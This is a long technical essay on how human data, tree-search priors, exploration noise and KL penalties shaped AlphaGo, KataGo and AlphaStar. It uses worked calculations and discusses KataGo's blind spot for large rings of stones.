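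The May 2024 network is the latest KataGo version in these tests, so it is unclear whether training since then has closed the gap. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but the vision transformer's result gives little reason to think this alone would help. David Wu, who first developed KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

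### Would human games have closed the gap?

KataGo never learned from human games, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused this weakness. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same weakness, so neither side ever exploits the mistake. Training on human games may not have prevented it, though, even if people find the danger easy to see.

Large rings of stones are rare in human games too. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer estimated that dangerous rings occur naturally in under 0.1 per cent of games, and that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. At that rate, the 160,000 human games that DeepMind used for the first AlphaGo would have contained fewer than 160 examples. Tseng and colleagues trained their KataGo variant on far more, with 18 per cent of its training games played against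 the adversary, and it still failed against new versions of the plan. Imitating so few human games therefore seems unlikely to have taught the general idea.

The direct test would be to attack a program that had started from human games. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Master are the obvious candidates, but DeepMind never released them. The cyclic plan has worked against several other strong programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which follow AlphaZero's self-play method. It has also worked against Tencent's FineArt, but that result can't settle the question because FineArt's code is closed.

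The closest evidence comes from networks that learned by imitation. Tseng and colleagues cite two 2024 projects that trained Go networks on recorded games by programs and people. One of these networks, a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, handled a set of cyclic positions better than a purely convolutional one but was still vulnerable. This suggests that learning from game records does not remove the vulnerability, though it does not show what training on human games alone would do, since some of the games were by programs.

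People probably have the advantage here because they can reason about the position. A novice who hears about the trick can trace the ring, count the empty points around it and work out that it is in danger, without having seen an example. Imitation learning would give a program the moves that people made in such positions, but not the reasoning behind them, which records of moves do not contain.

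The hand-picked starting positions did help, although KataGo had no human moves to copy and worked out the right ones by self-play. It became nearly immune to the original adversary, even though only a tiny fraction of its training games started from these positions. But someone has to find a weakness before anyone can pick positions that expose it, and in this case another program found it first.

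KataGo's developers had already used the method on the "flying dagger" joseki, a very complicated corner sequence that earlier programs misplayed. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer trained without those positions. It made several early mistakes when the professional Ryan Li played the flying dagger against it, and *Adversarial policies in Go* suggests that the old weakness had reappeared. This is only one game, and the two programs also differed in network type and strength. But the result is consistent with self-play leaving weaknesses even in a well-known opening, and with a few well-chosen training positions being able to correct them.

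## How a human prior steers tree search

KataGo's blind spot probably survived because self-play rarely led to the positions that would have exposed it. A tree search can similarly miss a good move if it uses its simulations on other moves. In AlphaGo, a policy trained to imitate people strongly influenced which moves the search simulated.

Silver and colleagues estimate that a typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so the search depends heavily on guidance from the human prior. In its match against Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov, but it made up for this by choosing them better.

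### The selection rule

The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board, which is called the root. Each simulation moves down the tree until it reaches a position at the edge, evaluates it, and updates the average value of every move along the way. At each step, it takes the move with the highest score:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average value of the positions that simulations reached after this move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
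- P is the move's prior, the probability that the policy network gives it.
- N is the number of times simulations have chosen any move from this position.
- n is the number of times they have chosen this move.
- c is a constant that sets how strongly the search explores.

The human prior enters this rule only through P. The second part of the score is a bonus for moves with a high P that the search has rarely tried. As a move collects visits, its bonus shrinks and its score depends more on Q. While a move goes unvisited, its bonus grows slowly as N rises, even if its prior is small. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

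### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not measurements from AlphaGo. Let c be 1.5. A favoured move has a prior of 0.5, a rare move has a prior of 0.0001, and the rare move's initial value is 0.1 lower. If we ignore all other moves and hold the favoured move's value steady, the rare move gets its first visit once

1.5 · 0.0001 · √N > 0.1 + 1.5 · 0.5 · √N / (1 + N)

The last term, the favoured move's own bonus, is tiny by the time the condition first holds, after about 454,000 simulations. A search of 1,600 simulations, the number AlphaGo Zero ran per move in training, would never try the rare move. To get even one visit, the move would need a prior of about 0.002, twenty times the prior it has here.

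The wait grows roughly with the inverse square of the prior, so it is about a hundred times as long for a move that is ten times rarer. With c at 5, the value AlphaGo used against Fan Hui, the wait in this example falls to about 49,500 simulations. The initial disadvantage can also vary during a game. In AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues set the value of every untried move to 0. If the program is winning and its favoured move has a value of 0.4, the rare move starts 0.4 behind and the wait is about 7 million simulations. If the program is losing, untried moves can start ahead of the favourite, so the search is broader.

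A low prior therefore delays a move without ruling it out, and with unlimited simulations the choice would depend on the moves' values. In a short search, however, the delay can have the same effect as ruling the move out. In the example, the favoured move already has 454,000 visits when the rare move gets its first, so the rare move would need at least that many more to become the most visited, even if it proved better. AlphaGo's match version reduced this problem by searching longer whenever the most visited move was not the one with the highest value.

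### Random noise at the root

The random noise in AlphaGo Zero's self-play training was a direct remedy for low priors. The program mixed it into the priors of the moves available at the root:

P = 0.75 · p + 0.25 · η

Here p is the network's probability for a move and η is the move's share of the noise. The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of numbers that add up to 1. Its parameter controls how evenly the total is divided. AlphaGo Zero set it to 0.03, which is so far below 1 that a few moves receive most of the noise and the rest receive almost none.

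Suppose the rare move in the example receives 30 per cent of the noise. Its prior rises to 0.075, and the search first visits it on the tenth simulation. If the favoured move receives none of the noise, its prior falls to 0.375, and the search first visits the rare move on the eighth simulation instead.

Evenly divided noise would have much less effect. Go has at most 362 possible moves in a position, counting the pass, so the noise would add only about 0.0007 to each move's prior probability, too little to produce a visit in 1,600 simulations. With uneven noise, on the example's assumptions, about 6 per cent of rare moves get a visit in a given search, and the noise boosts a different few in the next. A particular move would receive as much as 30 per cent of the noise only about once in 6,000 searches, but AlphaGo Zero ran a search for every move of millions of training games.

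The noise only makes the search examine a move. If the results are poor, Q falls and the search shifts to other moves. If they are good, the search visits the move more often, and the network learns to give it a higher prior. In the 2017 question-and-answer session, Silver recalled that even very late in training, AlphaGo Zero tried opening on the 6-4 point before quickly returning to the usual 3-4 point. He said the right kind of exploration was important for avoiding local optima, which are ways of playing that small changes cannot improve even though better ones exist. For the same reason, Anthony had considered giving all root moves equal priors in a similar program.

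AlphaGo Zero had no human prior, so the noise added to its move probabilities at the root of the search was meant to guard against the narrowness that a self-taught policy can develop. The same noise should also loosen a human prior. AlphaGo Master used the same search and learning algorithms as Zero, so it presumably trained with this noise, which would have given it a way to depart from human habits. But because the noise applies only at the root, it doesn't help the search foresee an opponent's unlikely reply further down the tree.

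### Moves 37 and 78

Two moves from the match against Lee Sedol had priors about as low as that of the rare move. Google reported a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, and the same chance for Lee's move 78 in the fourth. These figures came from a network trained to predict human moves, so they estimate how common a move is among the players the network learned from and don't directly measure the move's quality.

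AlphaGo played move 37 despite that prior. In the documentary about the match, transcribed as Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a team member describes looking up the move's probability afterwards and concludes that the program "went beyond its human guide". Under the selection rule, only a high Q could have outweighed the prior.

Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, attributes that high value to the value network, which had learned from self-play rather than from human games. If this is right, AlphaGo had learned to rate such positions highly before the match, and the search used those estimates. Bailey adds that another training run might never have explored such moves and so never learned their value. Bailey's explanation is an outsider's inference from the published design, but it fits the selection rule well.

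Longer searches must also have helped. AlphaGo could examine roughly 60,000 positions a second. At one position per simulation, it would finish the example's 454,000 simulations in about eight seconds, a small part of each player's two hours. A match search may therefore try a move that the prior keeps a short training search from trying at all.

Move 78 was a wedge that Lee played between AlphaGo's stones in the centre of the board. AlphaGo had been ahead but went on to lose. In the documentary, someone at the team's review of the game reads out a probability of 0.007 per cent for the move, or about 1 in 14,000. This figure alone doesn't establish that the human prior hid the wedge from the search and cost AlphaGo the game.

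In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a Go forum discussion, Uberdude infers that few of AlphaGo's simulations had included the wedge before Lee played it. AlphaGo keeps the part of its search tree that follows the move played and discards the rest, so it would have had little earlier search to reuse when responding to the wedge.

But once Lee had played the wedge, the move's prior no longer mattered, because AlphaGo could search from the new position. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, relays the commentators' view that AlphaGo made its mistake on the next move, move 79. In tweets reproduced by us-patent.info, Hassabis agreed and added that the value network's output was still around 70 per cent at that point and dropped sharply only at about move 87. So for several moves, AlphaGo misjudged positions that it could search.

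DeepMind knew before the match that AlphaGo had this kind of problem. In a documentary scene from that time, a team member describes areas of the game that the program understood very poorly, where it could treat a dead group of stones as alive. The team called these errors delusions and had not managed to remove them in time. beSUCCESS reported that, after the loss, Silver said a strong player might be able to push AlphaGo into one of the "holes in its knowledge". Hsu (2020), summarising a later interview, writes that the holes showed up in roughly one game in five, and that Silver had expected to lose one game this way.

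In June 2016, Aja Huang, AlphaGo's lead programmer, said that the policy network had failed to guide the search to the right continuation after the wedge at move 78, according to an account carried by O'Reilly. He said the team had since fixed the weakness, and that AlphaGo would now answer the wedge correctly and keep its lead. If so, AlphaGo lost because it answered badly, not because the wedge won by force.

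DeepMind's accounts therefore point to two faults, a wrong evaluation and poor guidance about what to play next. The human prior may have contributed to the poor guidance, since human games would have offered few examples of such a position. The wrong evaluation is harder to attribute to the prior, because the value network learned from AlphaGo's own games. The prior could still have affected it indirectly. If the imitation policy rarely proposed moves like the wedge, those games would have contained few of the resulting positions, leaving the value network little chance to learn to judge them. The accounts of the game neither confirm nor refute this conjecture.

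Later programs overcame these delusions. In Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, Silver describes a collection of 100 positions that had caused them. AlphaZero learned to handle every one without special training, and repeated runs from new random weights corrected the errors in roughly the same order. But AlphaZero also had a different network and training method, so its success does not show that human games had caused the errors. KataGo developed serious delusions about large rings of stones without seeing a human game.

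### Why the weaker policy guided the search better

A good prior greatly strengthens a search. When Silver and colleagues tested the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui, replacing its imitation network with a much simpler policy based on local patterns lowered its rating by 813 points.

The self-play network was a stronger player than the imitation network without search, but it was worse at guiding the search. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best move.

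The selection rule shows why this could matter. Suppose the best move in some position is one that neither network ranks first, and its initial value is again 0.1 below the favourite's. An imitation network might give the favourite a prior of 0.5 and this move 0.2 because human players disagree about which is better. With c at 1.5, the search tries the move on its fourth simulation. If a self-play network gives the favourite 0.95 and this move 0.01, the search doesn't try the move until nearly 190 simulations have passed. The self-play network may still play better without search, because its first choice is right more often. But a search can correct a wrong first choice if it tries the alternatives soon enough.

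The explanation is plausible, though Silver and colleagues introduce it with "presumably" and report no test of it. They found the opposite for evaluation, where a value network based on the self-play policy's games worked better in AlphaGo than one based on the imitation policy's. The best combination used human play to suggest moves and self-play to evaluate the resulting positions.

In 2016, human data helped AlphaGo find strong moves by directing its search towards several reasonable candidates. But because of the prior learned from that data, AlphaGo needed more search to find moves that people almost never play. This was true in every match because reinforcement learning never changed the network that proposed moves. AlphaGo Master also began with a human prior, but its training loop could raise the prior of any move that the search found to be good.

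Breadth does not have to come from people, despite the imitation network's advantage. The network it outperformed had learned by policy gradient, which tends to concentrate probability on one move. AlphaGo Zero's network used no human games and instead learned to match the search's visit counts, so a second or third move that the search had visited often kept a share of the probability.

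## How the starting policy sets the cost of finding a strategy

A tree search can correct a poor prior one move at a time. But some strategies bring a benefit only after a long series of choices, and a program may have to make all of them before it gets any sign that the strategy is good. How long it takes to find such a strategy depends on the probability that the starting policy assigns to the whole series. Starting from human data can make this probability far higher for one strategy and far lower for another.

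### Counting tries

If a policy carries out a strategy with probability p each time it plays, and only the complete strategy earns a reward, the first success takes 1/p tries on average. The chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent after 1/p tries and 95 per cent after three times as many. The policy can't improve its odds before its first success if every failure earns the same reward. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the basic policy-gradient update is zero until the policy succeeds, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*.

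If a strategy requires 20 choices, each with one right option out of ten, random play needs 10^20 tries on average to find it. A human prior that gives each right option a probability of 0.5 reduces this to 2^20, or about a million. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. At that rate, a million tries would take less than a day, and 10^20 would take more than a hundred billion years.

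Now suppose the strategy departs from human habit at j of the 20 choices, and the human prior gives the right option only 0.001 at each of those. The expected number of tries becomes

2^(20 − j) · 1000^j

Each additional departure makes the search from the human start 500 times as long. With five departures, the human start needs 3.3 × 10^19 tries, a third of what random play needs. With six, it needs 1.6 × 10^22, about 160 times as many as random play. The human start therefore needs fewer tries than random play only when the strategy has five or fewer departures.

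The crossover matters less than it seems to, because by then neither start would find the strategy in a practical amount of time. At AlphaGo Zero's rate, the human start would take about a year to find a strategy with one departure from habit and more than four centuries to find one with two. A human start does harm in practice only when random play has a realistic chance of success, which requires a shorter strategy. If the strategy has only five choices, random play needs 100,000 tries, while the human start needs 16,000 for one departure and 8 million for two.

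A program can mix the human prior with random play. If it sets the odds at each choice by weighting the two equally, it picks the right option with probability 0.3 where people favour that option and about 0.05 where they don't. The 20-choice strategy with six departures then takes about 1.3 × 10^15 tries instead of 1.6 × 10^22, but the strategy with no departures takes 29 billion instead of a million. The random noise in AlphaGo Zero's search involves a similar trade-off, though the search can also judge a move without playing out a whole game.

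Real strategies are usually more forgiving than this example, since many different series of choices may work and their probabilities add up. A network may also apply what it learns from one success to similar situations, but neither effect helps before the first success.

### Rewards along the way

If the program gets a reward after each right choice and can retry a wrong one, it can solve the choices one by one, so the tries needed for each choice add up instead of multiplying. A program that starts with random play needs ten tries per choice, or 200 in all. One that starts from human play needs two tries for each choice where people favour the right option and 1,000 for each where they don't.

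| Start | Departures from human habit | Expected tries, reward only at the end | Expected tries, reward after each choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any number | 10^20 | 200 |
| Human | 0 | 1 million | 40 |
| Human | 1 | 520 million | 1,038 |
| Human | 3 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 3,034 |
| Human | 5 | 3.3 × 10^19 | 5,030 |
| Human | 6 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 6,028 |

When there are intermediate rewards, starting from human data is slower than starting from random play if the strategy departs from human play even once. But the figures in the last column are all small, so the choice of starting policy hardly matters.

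Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove a general version of this contrast in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. Their learner must produce a sequence of N symbols, each chosen from k options. In the worst case, the number of reward queries it needs grows like k^N if it can check only finished sequences, and like N·k if it can check after every symbol. Their method draws half its guesses from the starting model and half at random, so when it can check after every symbol, even a very bad starting model can at most double the number of queries that random guessing would need.

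The proof assumes a simple kind of model and a checker that is always right. No such checker exists for Go. If one did, a program could play perfectly by choosing the moves it approved. Go programs instead use a value network to estimate how good the position is after each move, which probably helps explain why AlphaGo Zero didn't need human games. But these estimates can be badly wrong, as KataGo's were for its large rings of stones.

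### What a KL penalty allows

A policy may find a good strategy and still not adopt it, if training penalises departures from human play. With π and h again standing for the current and human policies, and R(a) for the average reward of action a, training under a KL penalty maximises

Σ π(a) · R(a) − β · Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/h(a))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, add a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

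R(a) − β · (ln(π(a)/h(a)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = h(a) · exp(R(a)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The same derivation appears in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). The best policy is the human policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

Suppose the human policy takes an action with probability 0.0001, or odds of 1 to 9,999, and that action earns 1 more reward than any other. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the extra reward multiplies those odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, which raises the action's probability to about 69 per cent. Doubling β to 0.2 reduces the multiplier to exp(5), or about 148, and the action's probability reaches only about 1.5 per cent.

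A reward advantage of 1 is also very large. If a win earns +1 and a loss −1, an action with that advantage leads to a win 50 percentage points more often. An action that leads to a win 5 percentage points more often has an advantage of 0.1, and at β = 0.1 its probability would rise only from 0.01 per cent to 0.027 per cent.

The penalty affects long strategies more, because it applies to every unusual choice. Suppose the 20-choice strategy above always wins and everything else always loses. At β = 0.1, the best policy under the penalty plays the strategy more than 99 per cent of the time if the strategy never departs from human habit, 48 per cent of the time with one departure, and 0.2 per cent with two. Training for longer does not change these percentages, and neither does showing the policy the winning strategy.

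A fixed penalty therefore imposes a hard limit, which would disappear if training started from the same human weights but dropped the penalty. AlphaStar's reinforcement learning used a penalty of this kind throughout, so some version of the limit applies to it.

A low probability under the human prior doesn't always mean that people rejected the action. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examines policies that choose actions from a continuous range, such as steering angles. Far from the situations in the demonstrations, a policy trained on them can concentrate its probability on too narrow a range of actions. The penalty for choosing any other action can then grow almost without limit, even though people never expressed a preference against it.

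One remedy, analysed by Huang and colleagues, is to periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, so that the penalty discourages sudden changes but not gradual ones. If each round reaches its best policy exactly, the policy after t rounds is proportional to h(a) · exp(t · R(a)/β). In the example with β = 0.2, the rare action has a probability of 1.5 per cent after one round, 69 per cent after two and 99.7 per cent after three, so the penalty briefly delays the rise in its probability but no longer caps it.

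### Can cleverer exploration avoid the cost?

The count of 1/p tries assumes that the program keeps sampling from the starting policy until it succeeds. A better method might choose each try to learn as much as possible from it. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) shows that this can greatly reduce the feedback needed, but that in the worst case it can't reduce the computation.

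They write about language models, where one try is a complete response. They measure a starting policy by its coverage coefficient, the largest value of π*(y)/h(y) over all responses y and all situations, where h is the starting policy and π* is the best policy under the KL penalty. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses a program must draw from the starting policy before it finds a good one by chance, so a high coefficient means poor coverage. In the example with a prior of 0.0001, the coefficient is about 6,900 at β = 0.1 and about 146 at β = 0.2. The stronger penalty shortens the search only because the best policy under it is closer to the human one.

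Foster and colleagues count the responses that somebody has to score separately from those that the program has to generate. They assume that a response's reward is a weighted sum of d numbers describing it, called features, plus a constant that can differ between prompts. Scoring a varied set of responses is then enough to estimate the weights, which predict the reward of every other response. The number of scores that known methods need depends on d and the accuracy required, but not on the coverage coefficient.

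A program that knows what a good response would look like must still find one. In Foster and colleagues' framework, it can obtain a response only by sampling from a linear softmax policy, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. They construct problems with a single hidden good response. The program can search through possible weights until it finds a policy that often produces this response, which takes a number of samples exponential in d. Or it can sample from the starting policy until the response turns up, which takes a number of samples roughly equal to the coverage coefficient.

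Their theorem sets rewards on a scale of 1 and lets C be the highest coverage coefficient that the problems may have. Unless a method scores at least an eighth of all possible responses, the number of samples it needs in the worst case is, up to a constant factor, at least

min{C, exp(1/(2β)), exp(β²d/2)}

When d is at least 1/β³, the last term is never the smallest, so it drops out. Foster and colleagues also give a method, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit. It generates many responses from the starting policy but obtains scores only for those whose features differ enough from the features of responses already scored. The number of scores it needs doesn't depend on the coverage coefficient, but its computation grows in proportion to that coefficient.

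At least in this setting, poor coverage therefore mainly increases the amount of computation needed, rather than the amount of feedback. This helps when feedback is hard to get, such as when people have to judge each result. It helps much less in self-play, where the rules determine each result automatically and generating the games takes most of the computation.

Exploring one choice at a time can also reduce the computation. If the best policy is at most twice as likely as the starting policy to make each choice, the ratio over 20 choices can still reach 2^20. Foster and colleagues describe a second method whose computation depends on the ratio for single choices, even though it receives rewards only for complete responses. It returns to promising partial responses and explores from there. To be efficient, it needs the best policy to have the same linear form at every choice, which is a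 demanding assumption.

It is unclear how much of this applies to deep networks. A linear softmax policy resembles a network in which training can change only the last layer. Foster and colleagues point to some evidence that language models behave roughly like this when engineers train them further, but they call extending the result to general policies perhaps the most important open question. The lower bound shows that some problems are hard, but it doesn't establish that Go or StarCraft is among them. A deep network can change its own features as it learns, which may make a rare strategy more probable before the program has ever tried it. The sampling assumption also doesn't fit every program. AlphaGo Zero added noise to its priors, so it could explore a move without its policy first suggesting it.

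### Why a confident policy changes slowly

Once a policy has found a better action, it still has to learn to prefer it, and ordinary policy-gradient training can be very slow to do so. A softmax policy stores a number θ(a) for each action, its preference, and gives the action a probability proportional to exp(θ(a)). For a single decision, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write the change in each preference as

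step size · π(a) · (r(a) − r̄)

where r(a) is the action's average reward and r̄ is the policy's current average. The factor π(a) causes the trouble. An action that the policy takes one time in 10,000 contributes to learning one time in 10,000, so its preference hardly moves however good it is.

Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. One policy starts by choosing them with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, and is close to the best policy after 100 updates. Another starts with 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, and takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action. At first, the second-best action's preference grows more than four times as fast as the best action's because the policy chooses it more often. The calculation uses exact average rewards, so sampling error doesn't cause the delay.

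Starting from human data can create the same situation wherever people favour a good option over a better one. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) explains how the policy then gets stuck. Suppose three actions have rewards of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.1, and the policy takes them 98, 0.1 and 1.9 per cent of the time, respectively. The occasional 0.1 rewards pull the average down to about 0.885, so the 0.9 action is better than average. The policy's preference for that action then grows about 130 times as fast as its preference for the best one. The policy becomes more confident in the wrong choice even though its average reward is rising.

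For a single decision with a separate preference for each action, a low starting probability for the best action delays success but does not prevent it. Mei and colleagues prove that after t updates the policy falls short of the best reward by at most 1/(c² · t), where c is the lowest probability of the best action during training and is always above zero. If the policy starts with K equally likely actions, c is at least 1/K, but if it starts out confident in a wrong action, c can be tiny. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the guarantee of eventual success to training on sampled rewards.

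The delay can still be very long. In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues prove that for some starting policies, the time needed to leave a bad preference is at least inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability. If that action is ten times as rare, the minimum time is ten times as long. The delay can be even longer when decisions depend on one another. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of decisions in which the policy's preference for the best action at one point keeps falling until the policy has learned what to do at others. Vinyals and colleagues describe a similar problem with aircraft in StarCraft.

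In at least one case, the starting weights alone permanently limit what a policy can learn. When actions share weights, an update that favours one action can also work against another. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives an example with two weights in which, from certain starting values, every update raises a weight that counts against the best action, so the policy never comes to prefer that action, however long it trains. Deep networks also share weights between actions but have far more of them, so the example doesn't show that starting from human data has this effect in practice.

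Training can be slow even when the starting policy often finds the best answers. Huang and colleagues construct a single decision for which the starting policy gives the best answers a probability of at least one in six, so sampling a few answers and keeping the best would solve it. Policy-gradient training first moves towards answers that are good but not the best, and the probability of the best ones becomes exponentially small before it recovers. A KL penalty towards the starting policy doesn't prevent this drop, because a penalty weak enough to allow the best policy is too weak to stop it. The number of updates needed to get within ε of the best reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε. With a strong penalty and a reference policy that moves along with the trained one, it grows only as about 1/ε³.

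Much of the slowness comes from the training rule. Mei and Osband study a rule that gives little weight to bad results from rare actions, since those results keep the policy's preferred action looking good. In the rule's limiting form, the time a policy needs to start leaving a bad preference grows only with the logarithm of how lopsided its starting probabilities are. This guarantee can fail when actions share parameters, but in a test with a small neural network classifying images of digits, the rule still recovered from bad starts faster than the standard one.

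AlphaGo Zero's training avoids the problem in another way. Its network learns to match the search's visit counts, so each update changes a move's preference in proportion to the gap between the move's share of the visits and its current probability. If a move has a prior of 0.0001 and the search gives it 40 per cent of the visits, the change is proportional to about 0.4. Under the policy-gradient rule, a reward advantage of 1 would produce a change proportional to 0.0001. AlphaGo Master could therefore have dropped a strong preference learned from human games soon after its search found a better move.

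## AlphaStar and its ablation of human data

AlphaGo Master could drop a human preference quickly because its tree search gave the network a better policy to learn from. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, had no search. It learned by a form of policy gradient, and a good plan in StarCraft II can take thousands of actions to carry out, so its starting policy should matter a lot. DeepMind measured how much it mattered with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributed.

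### Why StarCraft II is hard to explore

Each of the two players starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes. For each of its thousands of actions, AlphaStar chose an action type, the units to use, a target, and how long to wait before acting again. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that this gives about 10^26 possible choices at each step. The reward for winning or losing comes only at the end.

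The figure of 10^26 overstates the difficulty, because many of the choices have nearly the same effect. In *TStarBots*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2018) give the example of the Roach Warren, a building that lets players of the Zerg race produce units called roaches. When to build it matters a lot, but it hardly matters which worker builds it or exactly where. A program that starts with random play has to learn this. It also has to discover thousands of rules about prerequisites, which a person can read in a tutorial.

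A program that has learned all this can still get stuck. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of one that never learns to use aircraft. Its first clumsy attempts lose games, so training makes it use aircraft less, long before the program has had enough practice with them.

### How AlphaStar used human games

DeepMind began by training one policy for each of the game's three races (Protoss, Terran and Zerg) to imitate human play in 971,000 replays from players in the top 22 per cent. It then fine-tuned the policies on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players, rated above 6,200. Fine-tuning raised the policy's win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot from 87 to 96 per cent in games between two Protoss players. The imitation policies could build every unit in the game, and their play varied from one game to the next.

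Reinforcement learning started from these weights. Throughout it, a KL penalty discouraged each agent from moving away from the imitation policy.

DeepMind also used human games as plans for AlphaStar to follow. It summarised each replay in a record called z, which listed the build order and the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared in the game. AlphaStar's main agents received a randomly chosen z as an input and earned extra reward for matching it. One reward depended on how many edits would turn the agent's build order into the human one, and others depended on how many entries in z differed. Each of these rewards was active only a quarter of the time, and the agents also practised without a plan. DeepMind gave AlphaStar no plan when it later played people online.

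Finally, human play kept re-entering the training through AlphaStar's opponents. The three main agents, one for each race, trained in a league with nine "exploiters", which looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Exploiters that targeted the main agents returned to the weights learned by imitating humans every time they added a copy of themselves to the league. At the training speed Vinyals and colleagues report, this happened at least about once a day. The other exploiters returned to those weights a quarter of the times they added a copy, and the main agents never did.

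### What the ablation found

The ablation used a smaller set-up, in which agents trained for at most 10^10 steps on one map, with Protoss against Protoss and no exploiters. DeepMind rated each agent from 11,000 games against a fixed group of opponents. The table includes three simple bots for comparison.

| Agent | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
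| Built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation weights | 1,020 |
| Same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| Same, with the KL penalty and z | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent learned very little. Its rating was above that of the bot that never acts but well below that of the "very easy" bot. Removing all the human data lowered the agent's rating by 1,391 points, while the worst method DeepMind tried for choosing training opponents lowered it by 397.

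Reinforcement learning added surprisingly little when the human data supplied only the starting weights. It raised the rating by 84 points, which means winning between 55 and 62 per cent of games against the imitation policy. (The lower figure uses the formula that Vinyals and colleagues print, which has *e* where the standard Elo formula has 10.) The KL penalty then added 380 points and z another 140. So 520 of the 604 points gained after imitation came with methods that kept the agent near human play or rewarded it for following human plans. DeepMind added these methods in a fixed order, and z might have added more if it had come first.

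The starting weights still mattered a lot. Reinforcement learning reached 1,020 with them and 149 without them. But most of that difference came from imitation, which alone had reached 936 before reinforcement learning began.

DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), offers a possible explanation for why the agent improved so little when it was free to depart from human play. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, and ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on those. The neglected strategies come to look worse, and the agent eventually abandons them, losing skills it had learned from people. A penalty for departing from human play would slow this process. The explanation fits the ratings, but the ablation does not test it separately.

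The choice of test opponents may also have favoured agents trained with the penalty and z. The opponents were 40 early agents from the full league and 17 agents trained to follow hand-picked plans, such as an early attack with flying units. All descended from the imitation policy. An agent that had practised many human plans would be well prepared for them, so part of the gain may be readiness for human-like play rather than general strength. DeepMind wanted that readiness because AlphaStar was going to play people.

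A fixed KL penalty limits how far a policy can depart from human play, as the formula in the previous section implies, yet here it greatly improved the agent. Both can be true if the best play possible under the penalty was well beyond what the agent could reach in 10^10 steps. In a longer run, an agent without the penalty might overtake one with it. DeepMind does not report a run that started with the penalty and later removed it, which would be the most direct test of whether human data can serve as a temporary scaffold.

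### A failure within a budget

DeepMind states in its announcement that without some prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies, even with a diverse league. The ablation does not support so strong a claim. The agent without human data had no exploiters to train against, so the experiment did not test a full league starting from random weights. The experiment was also short. Its 10^10 steps would take a little over two days at the speed of DeepMind's hardware, about 50,000 steps per second for each agent, while AlphaStar trained for 44 days. The published chart shows only a final rating for each agent, so it is unclear whether the one without human data had stopped improving.

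The failure may also depend on how the program acts. In 2017, DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, released a research version of StarCraft II. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced it, reported that standard reinforcement learning agents could not beat even the easiest built-in bot in the full game. A year later, Sun and colleagues at Tencent trained TStarBot1, which did far better, also starting from random weights and without replays.

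They did this by replacing low-level actions with "macro-actions", short routines written by hand. One, for example, picks a random worker and has it build a Roach Warren in a random valid place. TStarBot1 chose a macro-action about every two seconds and was rewarded only for the final result. It trained against built-in bots of varying difficulty, so early on it met some opponents it could beat. After about 7 million games, it won 81 per cent of games against the hardest bot, which has unfair advantages. The macro-actions alone were not enough to achieve this, since a policy that chose among them at random won 13 per cent of games against the easiest bot and none against the others.

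Macro-actions contain a lot of human knowledge, but they don't include information about which strategies people prefer. TStarBot1's success therefore suggests that StarCraft programs need some way to make the space of actions manageable, and that human replays are only one option. The comparison is limited because TStarBot1 played only Zerg against Zerg on one map, and beating the built-in bots is much easier than beating good players.

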